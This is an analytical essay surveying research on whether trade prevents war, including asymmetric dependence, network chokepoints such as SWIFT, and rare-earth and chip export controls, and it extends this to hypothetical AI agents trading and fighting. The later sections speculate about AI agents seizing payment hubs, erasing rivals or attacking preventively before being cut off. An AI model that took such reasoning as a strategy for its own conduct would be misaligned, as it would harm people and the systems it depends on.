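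Russett and Oneal (1999), in *Assessing the Liberal Peace with Alternative Specifications*, tested the challengers' methods on data for 1950 to 1992. Across all pairs of states, they found no relationship between trade and peace. Among politically relevant pairs, which are neighbours or include a major power, more trade went with fewer disputes. Looking at these pairs separately makes sense because Bolivia and Nepal, for example, will not fight however little they trade. But the finding is less secure than it would be if it held across all pairs.

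Martin and colleagues point out that Barbieri did not control for distance, and this omission can reverse the result. Suppose 80 of 100 neighbouring pairs trade heavily, as do 100 of 1,000 distant pairs. Each year, 4 per cent of the neighbouring pairs that trade heavily clash, compared with 6 per cent of those that trade little. For distant pairs, the figures are 0.2 and 0.3 per cent. Heavy traders clash a third less often in both groups. But someone who ignored distance would find that 1.9 per cent of all heavy traders clash, compared with 0.4 per cent of the others, and would conclude that trade causes conflict.

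### Whether trade brings peace or peace brings trade

The opposite error is also possible, because fighting interrupts trade. Martin and colleagues estimated that a dispute cuts trade between the two sides by 22 to 38 per cent in the year it happens, depending on the method, and that trade takes more than a decade to recover fully. The two sides' trade with other countries hardly changes. Aizenman, Desbordes and Saadaoui (2026), in *Bilateral Conflict Risk and Trade*, also found large losses from armed conflict and from hostility over trade, but none from routine diplomatic friction. These results support Thoenig's premise that war disrupts trade. They also mean that peaceful pairs of states would trade more even if trade did nothing to keep them peaceful.

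In 2004, Keshk, Pollins and Reuveny tried to separate the effect of trade on conflict from the effect of conflict on trade. They estimated two equations together, one for each effect, and included other causes in both. They found that conflict reduces trade but trade does not reduce conflict.

Hegre, Oneal and Russett (2010), in *Trade Does Promote Peace*, reanalysed the data from this study and another with a similar result. They objected that one had left out distance as a cause of conflict and the other had not controlled properly for the size of the countries. Large countries and close neighbours both trade more and clash more, so either omission hides a peaceful effect of trade. With both controls, they found that trade reduced conflict and conflict reduced trade.

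Keshk and his co-authors answered that the correction has problems of its own. Researchers usually measure distance between capitals, although armies tend to gather at borders, and they have to make assumptions to fill gaps in the trade data. The dispute was therefore largely about measurement, and more equations of the same kind were unlikely to settle it.

Hegre and colleagues also argued on logical grounds that if violence damages commerce, trade must make conflict less likely, because national leaders would otherwise be irrational. But rational leaders may fight just as often if the trade they would lose is small compared with the other costs of war, or if, as Morrow argued, the other side's fear of losing trade emboldens an aggressor.

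Gartzke (2007) accepted that economic ties promote peace but argued that open capital markets and economic development account for more of the peace than trade does. His earlier work with Li and Boehmer had found that financial ties between states contribute to peace separately from trade. He reasoned that development makes land less worth conquering, because a rich economy depends more on skills and capital than on territory, and that open capital markets let governments show resolve by frightening investors. In *How the Wealth of Nations Conditions the Liberal Peace*, Mousseau, Hegre and Oneal (2003) had already tested whether wealth could explain away the effect of trade, and found that trade still had a substantial effect of its own on fatal disputes from 1885 to 1992.

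If development keeps the peace by making conquest less rewarding, this effect might not extend to AI agents, because a conqueror could use their chips and power plants.

### Trade with everyone else

Martin and colleagues distinguish bilateral trade, a state's trade with one particular partner, from multilateral trade, its trade with everyone else. In their model, bilateral trade raises what two states would lose by fighting each other, but multilateral trade lowers it. This distinction is important for agents with many possible suppliers.

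The reason is that a war damages the output of both sides, so each loses some of the goods that it and its rival used to make. A state that buys mostly from other countries uses fewer of those goods. Suppose a war would destroy a tenth of each side's output and make trade between them 40 per cent more expensive, without affecting trade with anyone else. Suppose also that the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily buyers switch between different countries' goods, is 5. If a state spends *b* per cent of its income on its rival's goods and *m* per cent on other countries' goods, the model puts its loss from war, as a percentage of income, at roughly

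12.5 + 0.4*b* − 0.025*m*

A state that spends 5 per cent of its income on its rival's goods and 30 per cent on everyone else's would lose 13.75 per cent of its income in a war with that rival. Doubling its purchases from the rival would raise the loss to 15.75 per cent. Doubling its purchases from everyone else would instead lower the loss to 13 per cent, so the state would have slightly less reason to make concessions in a dispute.

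To test this, they compared trade with disputes four years later, so that a dispute could not have caused the trade figures. They also controlled for distance, size, alliances, democracy and past conflicts. Bilateral trade reduced the risk of a dispute and multilateral trade raised it, mostly for countries close to each other. The multilateral result held up in nearly every variation they tried. The bilateral result was weaker, and it disappeared when they compared each pair of countries only with itself over time. They attributed this to errors in the trade figures of countries that fight each other, because such errors tend to hide a real effect.

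They then estimated how thirty years of globalisation had changed the risk of a dispute between two countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart. In 2000 that risk averaged 4.46 per cent a year. It would have been 4.81 per cent with bilateral trade at its 1970 level, 3.41 per cent with multilateral trade at its 1970 level, and 3.67 per cent with both at their 1970 levels. The growth of trade as a whole had therefore raised the risk by about a fifth. For countries more than 2,000 kilometres apart, it had made hardly any difference.

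The model also implies that open world trade makes the largest wars less likely. If every state belongs to one of two warring blocs, none is left outside to trade with. Martin and colleagues could not test this with data on pairs of states.

Other researchers have disputed the multilateral result. Lee and Pyun, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Free Trade and Peace* (2019), used 243,225 observations for the same fifty years and found that trade with the whole world also promotes peace, though more for distant countries than for neighbours. To rule out other explanations, Martin and colleagues had partly used events that changed a country's trade for reasons unrelated to its disputes, such as the tariff cuts that Europe offered poor countries from 1971. Ito reran their code on data for 1976 to 2014 and found impossible values in the tariff variable. After he corrected them,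 the method no longer gave usable results. The effects also disappeared with the four-year delay. They appeared only when he compared trade and disputes in the same year, and in that comparison a dispute could have caused the low trade.

The finding that multilateral trade raises the risk of conflict is thus much less secure than it looked in 2008. The reasoning still makes sense when suppliers can replace one another, since an AI agent with many sellers of the same good would lose little by fighting one of them. Diversifying would also make the agent harder to coerce. Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2025), in *The Fragmentation Paradox*, found this trade-off between resisting coercion and having less to lose from conflict in a model of American decoupling from China.

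Martin and colleagues accept that their prediction may reverse when goods are complements, meaning they are useful only together. An agent that runs a chip factory might need a machine from one agent, a chemical from another and wafers from a third. Buying more kinds of input from more agents would then give it more to lose from a war with any one of them, because losing a single input would stop production. So the number of an agent's trading partners does not show how much trade restrains it.

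### Air routes as a natural experiment

The most convincing evidence that trade itself causes peace comes from changes in transport. *The "Peace Dividend" of International Trade* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses data on pairs of countries worldwide from 1962 to 2014, when flying goods became much cheaper relative to shipping them. This helped pairs whose sea route was much longer than their air route far more than others. A ship from Lithuania to Iraq must travel about 14,000 kilometres, through the Suez Canal and round to the Persian Gulf, while the direct air route is less than 3,000. Germany and Norway already had a short sea route, so cheaper flights made little difference to them.

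Coastlines do not depend on which countries are likely to fight. The researchers could therefore isolate the part of trade growth between each pair of countries that came from geography and better aircraft, and they found that the pairs whose trade grew most for these reasons became more peaceful. *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, which one of the researchers, Christopher Meissner, co-wrote for the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that each doubling of trade reduces militarised conflicts by roughly 30 per cent. The conflicts that still occurred were less intense, and governments were less likely to regard each other as threatening rivals. The effects were largest in East and Southeast Asia.

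The Soviet Union provided a second experiment when it opened its airspace in 1985. Flights between Western Europe and East Asia suddenly became shorter, trade between the affected countries rose sharply, and the researchers found the same result.

If the 30 per cent estimate applied to neighbours with a 4.46 per cent yearly risk of a dispute, doubling their trade would lower the risk to about 3.1 per cent. Over ten years, the chance of at least one dispute would fall from about 37 to 27 per cent, treating each year as independent. The reduction is worthwhile, but most of the risk would remain.

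Wesseler (2024), in *The Ties that Bind*, used the same contrast between air and sea routes with a better measure of dependence, which is how far a country's real wages would fall if it stopped trading with one partner. Countries that became more dependent on each other voted more alike at the United Nations. They also imposed fewer sanctions on each other and had fewer moderately hostile disputes, though Wesseler presents these last two findings only as associations.

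The natural experiments isolate the effect of trade only if air routes affect conflict through trade alone, but aircraft also carry people. After the Soviet Union opened its airspace, trade increased even in goods that do not usually travel by air, probably because business travel became easier. Some of the peace may therefore come from personal contact, as Montesquieu expected, and AI agents that deal with each other over a network would not get that benefit in the same way. Cheaper long-range flight also makes distant enemies easier to attack, which would make the measured effect of trade too small.

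Other methods suggest a smaller effect. Ito followed each pair of countries over time and controlled for conditions in each country in each year. He found that when two democracies doubled their trade, their yearly chance of a dispute fell by about 0.05 percentage points, or about a tenth of the average risk of 0.44 per cent in his data. Errors in the trade data may partly explain why his estimate is lower.

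CSIS concludes that broad efforts to reduce trade dependence will, on average, make conflict more likely. That follows if countries cut trade with their rivals. The estimate does not cover a country that keeps trading with its rival but buys more from everyone else, a case on which Martin and colleagues disagree with Lee and Pyun.

The effect of trade also depends on the kind of goods. One earlier study that Wesseler reviews, covering twelve industries from 1970 to 1997, found that trade reduced conflict less when the goods were easy to take by force. Another, covering 1962 to 2000, linked trade in energy, non-ferrous metals and electronics to more conflict, and trade in chemicals and arms to less. AI agents would probably trade heavily in electricity, metals and chips. If these patterns held for them, trade would restrain them less than the average estimate suggests.

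### From states to AI agents

These estimates would apply best to AI agents that resembled states, with comparable strength and a continuing need for each other's goods. Agents could differ from states in ways that would change how much a doubling of trade reduced conflict.

A war puts a state's people and cities at risk, but an agent with copies stored elsewhere would lose less by fighting. Such copies would make trade a stronger restraint between equally protected agents and a weaker one on an attacker that was better protected than its victim. In the bargaining example from Gartzke and colleagues, A makes a demand of B, and war would cost A $20 and B anything up to $40. Only B knows its own cost. By Polachek and Xiang's formula, trade worth $4 to each side cuts the chance of war from 25 to 15 per cent, a reduction of two fifths. If backup copies halved the cost of war for both sides, the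 same trade would cut the chance from 25 to 5 per cent, because lost trade would be a larger part of what each side stood to lose. If they halved it only for A, the same trade would cut the chance from 37.5 to 27.5 per cent, a reduction of just over a quarter.

States also rarely annihilate each other. An AI agent that erased its rival would save permanently on weapons, a gain that Garfinkel and Syropoulos analysed, so trade would have to outweigh a larger benefit from fighting. This suggests that trade would restrain AI agents less than the estimates for states imply. Martin and colleagues found a larger but much less precise effect of bilateral trade when they counted only full-scale wars, and very few of those wars threatened to eliminate a country.

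Exporters, workers and voters who lose when trade stops can press a state's leaders to keep the peace. Ito found that trade was associated with peace mainly between democracies, and that the link was weak or absent when an authoritarian state was involved. He argues that a government that doesn't face elections can ignore the people a war would hurt. An AI agent made up of copies working to one plan would have no lobby of exporters either, so trade might restrain it less. But a unified agent would bear the whole loss from a conflict itself, while an autocrat can start a war whose costs fall on other people, and this would make trade a stronger restraint on the agent. It is unclear which effect would be larger, and the comparison with autocracies covers only the effect of lobbying.

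The balance of power between most states changes slowly. Martin and colleagues could use four-year-old trade figures because a country's position seldom changes much in that time. An agent that doubled its output every year would be sixteen times as large after four years. A rival that foresaw this might attack early despite profitable trade, so the estimates are probably too optimistic for agents that grow this quickly. Fast growth also discourages conflict in one way, because a fast-growing agent loses more from even a short interruption in its supplies.

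The conflicts missing from the data may matter most for AI agents. The database covers disputes between recognised states and excludes colonial wars and covert operations. It would not count the European seizure of land from Native Americans, with whom colonists traded for generations, or a secret break-in to another government's computers. Conflicts between very unequal AI agents might resemble colonial ones, and agents of any size might steal from each other over networks. The estimates for states don't measure how well trade prevents either kind of conflict, and they probably overstate how well it would protect a weak agent.

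## Unequal dependence and its use as a weapon

Trade between unequal partners can prevent a war and still give one side power over the other. The economist Albert Hirschman analysed this power in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), using Germany's trade with south-eastern Europe in the 1930s as one of his main examples. By 1938 Germany bought more than half of Bulgaria's exports, but these made up only a tiny part of Germany's imports. If the trade had stopped, most Germans would hardly have noticed, while Bulgaria would have had to find new buyers for most of its exports. Hirschman argued that a country has power over a trading partner if it can stop an exchange that the partner needs more than it does, a relation known as asymmetric dependence.

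In the earlier example of a prize worth 100, agents A and B would each lose 5 by fighting, and both prefer peace if A gets between 55 and 65. Now suppose that war would also end trade worth 10 to B and nothing to A. A still insists on at least 55, but B would let it have as much as 75. Both now prefer a wider range of deals to war, so peace is easier to reach, but B may get less of the prize. If they settle in the middle of the range, A's share rises from 60 to 65, and half of B's gain from trade goes to A.

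A can threaten to stop trading instead of threatening war, and B would give up anything less than 10 to prevent that. This threat is easier to believe than a threat to fight, because A loses nothing by carrying it out. If A would lose 1, B might refuse and expect A to back down, though A could still stop trading to show its other customers that it carries out its threats.

So far we have assumed that B can refuse A's demands and go back to living without trade, so it can't lose more than it gained. In practice, B may not be able to go back. Suppose B saves 2 a year by buying chips from A, and closes its own chip factory. If A stops selling, B will lose 12 while it rebuilds. After three years B has saved 6, but A can demand almost 12 to keep selling. B is then worse off than if it had kept making its own chips, and A can make the same demand again later.

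Hirschman also described a supply effect, in which a country uses trade to stock up on materials and moves its purchases to reliable partners. The economist Barry Eichengreen, writing on interest.co.nz, sees the same behaviour today in countries that stockpile rare earths, build up their own semiconductor industries and shift trade towards friendly countries.

### How networks grow hubs

Hirschman's Bulgaria could in principle have escaped by finding other partners. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes a form of power that is harder to escape. Finding other partners does not help if money or messages can reach them only through a hub that an adversary controls. Weaponized interdependence is the use of such a hub to spy on or coerce those who depend on it.

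Hubs form largely because they are efficient. A hundred banks would need 4,950 connections to link each one directly to every other, but only a hundred if they all connect to one exchange. New members also tend to join whichever network already has the most users, and the hub's operators learn from handling all the traffic. A competitor then has to offer a better service and persuade many users to move at about the same time. Keohane and Nye expected global networks to have several hubs and to become less unequal over time, but Farrell and Newman argue that the important networks have become more centralised.

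One of their examples is SWIFT, the system banks use to send one another payment instructions. In the 1970s a New York bank, now Citibank, was developing its own messaging system, and its competitors worried about depending on that system. A group of European and American banks therefore built SWIFT as a cooperative, and nearly all banks came to depend on it. By 2016 some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries used it, and it carried over 6.5 billion messages a year.

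Whoever controls a hub can watch what passes through it. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which one observer could watch everyone inside. In 1992 SWIFT refused to share its records with an international body that fights money laundering. After the attacks of September 2001 the US Treasury demanded the data under American law, and SWIFT could hardly refuse, because it kept a copy of its records in Virginia. The Treasury used the records, secretly at first, to trace the financing of terrorism.

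The controller can also cut users off, which is the chokepoint effect. In 2012, under American pressure, the European Union banned financial messaging services for listed Iranian banks, and SWIFT disconnected them. If the United States and the EU had only closed their own markets, those banks could have turned to partners elsewhere. Iran made reconnection a priority in the negotiations over its nuclear programme, and the deal included it. The disconnection's contribution to the deal is hard to determine because Iran faced many other sanctions.

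Controlling a hub also requires legal power over it. Farrell and Newman expected the United States to need European agreement to cut anyone off from SWIFT, which is based near Brussels. When the United States left the Iran deal in 2018, the EU opposed a new cut-off, but SWIFT disconnected important Iranian institutions anyway under the threat of American sanctions. On the internet, by contrast, the United States could collect much information through its technology companies, but it seldom cut other countries off because it had committed itself to keeping online commerce free of government control and thought an open internet served its interests. Farrell and Newman say their argument doesn't cover commodities that have many sellers and need no shared network.

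### Rare earths, chips and AI models

China refines more than 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 elements. Since April 2025 its exporters have needed a licence for every sale of any of seven of these elements, including dysprosium and terbium, which manufacturers use in the strong magnets of electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. In October 2025 China announced controls on five more, and for the first time it claimed authority over goods that foreign companies make abroad with Chinese rare earths. It suspended the October rules for a year as part of a deal that, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), followed a summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump. On 9 November 2026, a day before the suspension would have ended, China extended it to 10 January 2027. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires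 January 10* (2026) notes that the April licences remain in force.

China has treated some metals that chipmakers use in much the same way. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that China extended its suspension of a general ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January 2027, but kept its ban on sales to American military users. Extensions of only two months preserve the threat of a renewed ban, but they also give buyers a strong reason to look for other suppliers, which would eventually weaken that threat.

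The attempt to control foreign-made goods follows an American precedent. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and its rules covered many foreign products that rely on American technology. But the most advanced lithography machines come only from the Dutch company ASML, so the United States also needed the Dutch government's cooperation. The United States and China have each found a product that the other can't quickly replace.

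On 12 June 2026 the US government applied export controls to AI models themselves, ordering Anthropic, an American AI company, to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States and those working for Anthropic, so the company switched the models off for every customer, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that the directive did not specify the security concerns behind it and that Anthropic called it a misunderstanding. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

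Rare-earth licences take effect slowly because buyers can draw on their stocks, but this order cut off access to the models within hours. The damage was probably limited, because Anthropic had released Fable 5 widely only that week and few customers could have come to depend on it yet. A similar order a year after a release would do much more harm.

Although the order targeted foreigners, it also stopped Americans from using the models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need controls that check the nationality of AI users. If providers introduce such checks, a future order could spare American customers, and the government would have less reason to hesitate before issuing one.

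### A cheaper peace and a higher risk of war

A country that depends on a rival can protect itself by trading less with it, a policy known as decoupling. Mayer and colleagues modelled how decoupling affects the chance of war. Two governments have a dispute, and each leader privately knows how much a war would hurt their country. Each announces a figure for that loss, which is negative if they claim war would bring a gain. If the two figures add up to zero or less, the talks fail and the countries fight. Otherwise the side that announced the greater loss pays the other side half the difference. Each leader is tempted to announce a low figure to pay less, so the talks can fail even when a deal would have suited both.

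Suppose that *C* and *D* are the two countries' economic losses from war, as percentages of their consumption, and that *η* again measures how much the leaders hide from each other. On average the first country pays the second

(*C* − *D*)/2

and, as in Thoenig's model, the chance of a peaceful settlement is

((*C* + *D*)/*η*)²

up to a maximum of 1. The price of peace therefore depends on the difference between the two losses, and the risk of war on their sum.

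If *C* is 16, *D* is 12 and *η* is 28, the two countries always settle, and the first pays 2 per cent of its consumption on average. If it buys less from its rival and so reduces its own loss from war to 14, it pays only 1 per cent on average when they settle. But the combined loss falls to 26, which raises the chance of war from zero to about 14 per cent. In this model talks fail only when the losses that the two leaders privately expect add up to relatively little, so the first country's leader expects to lose only about 3.9 per cent in the average war. The country's expected loss, counting both payments and wars, falls from 2 to about 1.4 per cent, so decoupling is worth the added risk of war.

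This changes if decoupling also makes the rival less dependent. Suppose the same cut in trade reduces each country's loss by 1, to 15 and 11. The first country still pays 2 per cent, since the difference between the two losses is the same. The chance of war is still 14 per cent, and the first country's expected loss rises to about 2.4 per cent.

According to Mayer and colleagues, the United States and China resemble this second case. They assumed a conventional war that would cut each country's output by 13 per cent and disrupt trade. In the mid-1990s China had more to lose, and they estimated that it made concessions equivalent to 0.2 per cent of American consumption to keep the peace. As the United States bought more from China the gap closed, and by 2015 the concessions had effectively disappeared. They then simulated a 25 per cent increase in the cost of importing Chinese goods into the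 United States, which cut those imports to about a third of their previous level. But the lost exports lowered Chinese wages, so China bought less from America and both countries had less to lose from a war. China's small concessions hardly changed, and the chance of settling a dispute peacefully fell by about 3 percentage points. The best tariff for the United States was 8 per cent, compared with 13 per cent if it ignored the risk of war.

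The concessions are inferred from estimated war losses rather than observed. The 3-point fall depends on an assumption with even less support. Mayer and colleagues had no data on *η*, which measures how much the two governments hide from each other, so they set it at the highest value for which a dispute in 2018 was certain to end peacefully. Any reduction in the combined loss then creates some risk of war. With a slightly lower *η*, a small tariff would have created no such risk. With a much higher *η*, war is already likely, and making it less damaging matters more. If fewer than about 60 per cent of disputes would end peacefully anyway, the best tariff rises to 13 per cent or more.

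Russia and Ukraine are a harder test, because they did go to war. Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2026), in *Can sanctions deter wars?*, used the same approach and assumed that peace was certain in 1995, a year after Russia had promised to respect Ukraine's borders. Ukraine had far more to lose, since the fighting would be on its territory. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Ukraine halved its imports from Russia. They estimate that this reduced what Ukraine would lose in a war by nearly 2 per cent of its consumption, but raised the chance of war by more than 5 percentage points, to about 6 per cent in 2021.

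They then asked whether sanctions could have compensated for this. If Western countries had credibly announced in 2021 that an invasion would trigger the sanctions they had in place by 2022, the chance of war would have fallen to 2.5 per cent. Threatening the larger 2024 package would have reduced it almost to zero. Sanctions that applied whether or not Russia invaded would have raised the risk slightly, because Russia would already have lost the trade and had less left to lose. This supports Hirschman's view that power comes from being able to stop an exchange. Someone who has already stopped it has much less to threaten with, unless they offer to restart it.

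These results are implications of the model, and the invasion doesn't confirm them. The model gave the war a 6 per cent chance, so the invasion is compatible with the model, but also with many other explanations. Mayer and colleagues based the losses on the war as it turned out, and Russia's leaders may have expected a much shorter one. The results also don't imply that Ukraine was wrong to reduce its dependence on a country that had just seized part of its territory. CSIS warns against broad decoupling but accepts the case for narrow efforts to build spare capacity where suppliers are concentrated, and it mentions Europe's reliance on Russian gas before 2022 as an example of the danger of such concentration.

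### Who could cut off an AI agent

In this argument, the party at the chokepoint need not be a state. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines the condition in terms of any "actor" that exploits its position in a network to bargain better. An AI agent that owned a hub might use it more freely than a government does. The United States needed laws and subpoenas to get data from SWIFT, and its own commitments limited how it used its position on the internet. An agent that ran the system itself could read the records without a subpoena, though governments might still be able to punish it.

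A chokepoint gives whoever controls it more power the sooner a cut-off hurts and the longer it takes to find a replacement. Losing electricity or computing power hurts soonest. An agent that runs in another agent's data centre stops when the owner disconnects it, and the owner may also be able to copy its software and read its plans. Keeping copies with several hosts protects the agent against disconnection, but each extra host may be able to read them. Losing a chip supplier takes longest to hurt, since an agent could keep using its existing chips for years, but replacing the supplier might take just as long.

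Payment and identity services would work more like SWIFT. Agents that trade with strangers need to move money and know whom they are dealing with, and the most useful service to join is the one most agents already use. An agent that lost access to it might have plenty of electricity and chips but find nobody willing to sell to it. The service would also record who traded with whom. Agents that run on another company's model also depend on access to that model, as the June withdrawal shows, but this chokepoint is weaker if a nearly equal model is available elsewhere.

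AI agents might create fewer hubs than banks did. Software can easily maintain thousands of direct connections, so agents would benefit less from a hub that cuts 4,950 connections to a hundred. Banks also stayed with SWIFT partly because leaving was useless unless others left too. Agents that could make binding conditional promises, of the kind Clifton describes, could each promise to move to a new payment system if enough others did, and then move together. Neither ability would help them replace a chip factory or a power grid, so the most lasting chokepoints among AI agents would probably be physical.

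### Stockpiles, substitutes and seizure

A dependent agent has reason to prepare for a cut-off even if it never happens. In the prize example, B would lose 10 if trade stopped. If a stockpile halved that loss, A's share in the middle of the range would fall from 65 to 62.5, so B would gain by building the stockpile as long as it used less than 2.5 in resources. B could have used those resources for something else if A had been unable to threaten it.

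The stockpile also reduces the combined loss from war from 20 to 15. Suppose the agents hide information from each other, and a combined loss of 20 is just enough to make peace certain. With a loss of 15, the chance of a settlement would fall to 56 per cent by the same formula. B would be better protected against threats but more likely to end up in a war. A could prevent this by promising not to exploit its position, if B could trust the promise.

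As with Thompson's superintelligence, patience might restrain the holder of a chokepoint even without a promise. Suppose the holder could charge its users 3 a period forever, or squeeze 12 out of them at once, after which they would build a substitute and never return. Squeezing is better only if its discount factor is below 0.75. Even the threat of a squeeze can lead dependants to look for substitutes. Before the First World War, Britain had a near monopoly of undersea telegraph cables and planned to use them against its enemies' economies, and Germany tried to escape its control by developing wireless. After the American threats over Iran in 2018, European politicians began to discuss a payment system of their own. An AI agent may be able to build substitutes much faster than states can, which would make squeezing less profitable in the long run. But it would also shorten the time a chokepoint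 stays valuable, and so tempt its holder to use it early.

Dependants could also try to capture the chokepoint. An agent that broke into a payment service could watch and exclude everyone else, which might be worth far more than the service's income. A chip factory, with its many suppliers, is a less attractive target. An agent may also attack a rival before the rival can cut it off, depending on what it expects from future trade.

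### Whether mutual chokepoints can balance

If A and B each control something that the other needs, neither can safely use it as a weapon. If each would lose 10 in trade from a war or a cut-off, the range in the prize example runs from 45 to 75, and its middle is back at 60. B no longer has to make extra concessions to keep the peace, and the combined loss is larger than when only B was dependent. In Mayer and colleagues' formulas, a small difference between the two sides' losses reduces the concessions needed for peace, and a large sum makes peace likely. Mutual chokepoints can provide both a small difference and a large sum, whereas decoupling reduces the difference at the expense of the sum. Farrell and Newman report Nye's similar point about computer networks, that states are less likely to launch attacks that would also damage themselves.

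The United States and China may be approaching such a balance, with chips on one side and rare earths on the other. Both have held back some of the restrictions they could impose, but both are also trying to become less dependent, and whichever succeeds first will regain an advantage. A balance between two AI agents would likewise last only as long as neither could replace what the other supplied.

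The two cut-offs would also have to hurt at about the same speed. Suppose A supplies B's electricity and B supplies A's chips, and each would lose the same amount over ten years if the exchange stopped. If A cuts the power, B stops working as soon as its reserves run out. If B stops selling chips, A hardly suffers for a year or two, which gives it time to attack. B could correct this by storing a year's supply of energy or building its own generators, and a stockpile would help to keep the peace because B could hold out for longer while the loss of chips began to hurt A.

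Agents that control no chokepoint would get nothing from such a balance. Several weak agents might become important together, for instance by jointly controlling most of the supply of some metal, but each could profit by selling separately to the strong. Weak agents could also insist on hubs that no single party can switch off. Joint ownership alone would not be enough, since SWIFT's member banks owned it and governments with power over it still decided whom it would serve. A payment or identity service could instead run as identical copies on many agents' machines in different places, with rules that prevent any single agent from excluding another. A power plant or a chip factory can't be copied that way, so weak agents would need several separate suppliers of electricity and chips that are unwilling or unable to act together.

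## Expected trade, shifting power and preventive attack

An agent that depends on a supplier has to guess whether the supplier will keep selling. The earlier comparisons of attacking and trading assumed that trade would last as long as peace did. If the agent expects to be cut off, peace is worth less to it, and it may do better to attack before its stocks run out.

The political scientist Dale Copeland based his theory of war on what a party believes about its future access to trade, as distinct from its trade today. He thinks dependence on trade restrains a state that expects the trade to continue and pushes a state toward war if it expects to lose it. Copeland (1996), in *Economic Interdependence and War*, pointed out that Germany and Japan had depended on trade more in the 1920s than when they went to war, so dependence alone can't have driven them to fight. High levels of trade don't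 guarantee peace either, since the First World War began when the world economy was more integrated than ever.

### Present and expected trade

Copeland later expanded the theory into a book, and *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016) contains three reviews of it and his reply. Copeland gives the example of a state that produces 100 on its own and 110 with trade. It has to specialise to trade, so its output falls to 85 if its partner cuts it off. He puts its dependence at 25, the 10 it gains from trade plus the 15 it would lose in adjusting to a cut-off.

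Suppose this state could seize the supplies it needs in a war that would cost it 60. It has no reason to do so while it expects the trade to continue. If it expects a permanent cut-off, it would lose 25 a year, and those losses would exceed the cost of the war in under two and a half years.

Patrick Shea, one of the reviewers, objected that a state can reverse its specialisation and get back to 100. Copeland answered that its rivals might have grown to 115, 120 or 130 by then, and that great powers care about their relative position. His answer applies more strongly to fast-growing AI agents, which have the most to lose from an interruption. If such an agent expects a rival to cut it off anyway, staying at peace no longer protects its growth.

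Pessimism about trade can also be self-fulfilling. Copeland describes a "trade-security spiral", in which a state that fears for its supplies tries to secure them by extending its influence abroad. Its partners see this as a threat and restrict trade, which confirms the original fear. Two AI agents could enter such a spiral if one built its own chip factories as insurance and the other took this as preparation for war.

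Several critics doubt that the theory is new. Benjamin Fordham, another reviewer, argued that the opportunity cost of war has always meant future losses, and that scholars used present trade only as a convenient measure of them. Gartzke (2017) makes the same point in *Theoretical and Methodological Reflections on Economic Interdependence and War*. They seem to be right, but the shift from present to expected trade still matters, because the volume of trade between two agents is a poor guide to the danger of war unless we also know how long they expect the trade to last.

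Gartzke's more serious complaint is that Copeland says too little about how leaders form their expectations. If war depends on beliefs about trade, two states could fight over a trade cut-off that neither intended. Monteiro and Debs likewise criticise Copeland for not tracing expectations back to objective causes.

### Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941

Copeland's book covers forty periods of crisis or war among great powers between 1790 and 1991. According to a review in Responsible Statecraft, he found that economic interdependence had a moderate to strong effect in thirty of them. Fordham objected that the sample leaves out great powers that had little conflict, such as Britain and the United States after their dispute over Venezuela's border in 1895–96. Gartzke adds that trade may stop states from becoming rivals, which would keep them out of the sample. The count is therefore evidence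 that fears about trade are common when great powers clash, but not that such fears usually lead to a clash.

Copeland argues that German leaders before 1914 expected their rivals to shut them out of markets and raw materials, even though German trade was still growing. Engelsberg Ideas' *Did globalisation cause the First World War?* describes the historian William Mulligan's view that interdependence made states feel vulnerable, and that their efforts to protect themselves militarised the whole system. But the article also suggests that economic ties gave the great powers strong reasons to avoid war during the severe crises of the previous four decades.

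The outbreak of war in 1914 can also be explained without trade. The political scientist Jack Levy has argued that Germany wanted to stop Russia from growing stronger, and Russia was due to finish modernising its army and railways by 1917. In a 2017 H-Diplo/ISSF forum on the war's origins, the historian Marc Trachtenberg accepted that German leaders thought in terms of preventive war, but found much the same thinking among Russian and French leaders. If leaders on both sides thought that time favoured the enemy, some of them must have been wrong. Germany's case is therefore better evidence that fear of decline causes wars than that the fear was mainly about trade.

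Japan is a better case for Copeland. It bought most of its oil from the United States, which cut off the supply in 1941. Shea asked why Japan did not attack before the embargo, if expectations were what mattered. Copeland replied that nobody in the 1920s foresaw the collapse of world trade, and that Japan tried three rounds of diplomacy in 1941 to restore its supplies. It moved decisively towards war only in late November, once it was clear that President Roosevelt would not relent.

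Copeland also explains that Roosevelt refused to restore Japan's oil supply because Japan would probably then have attacked the Soviet Union, which was already struggling to survive Germany's invasion. Restoring trade might therefore have prevented war between Japan and the United States but made war between Japan and the Soviet Union possible.

The reviewers offered other reasons for Japan's decision. Richard Maass noted that Japanese leaders had for half a century wanted to dominate Manchuria, which makes it hard to tell fear of decline from ambition. Fordham pointed out that political assassinations had helped bring uncompromising men to power, and that many of them thought Japan would probably lose. The embargo explains well why Japan attacked the United States in December 1941, but not why its leaders refused to give up the ambitions that had provoked the embargo.

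Statistics can't easily settle these questions, because nobody surveyed past leaders about what they expected. Copeland suggests using high tariffs as a rough sign that a state expects trade to shrink. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* notes the same difficulty in testing whether leaders fight because they expect a rival to grow stronger.

### Why a rising power can't buy peace

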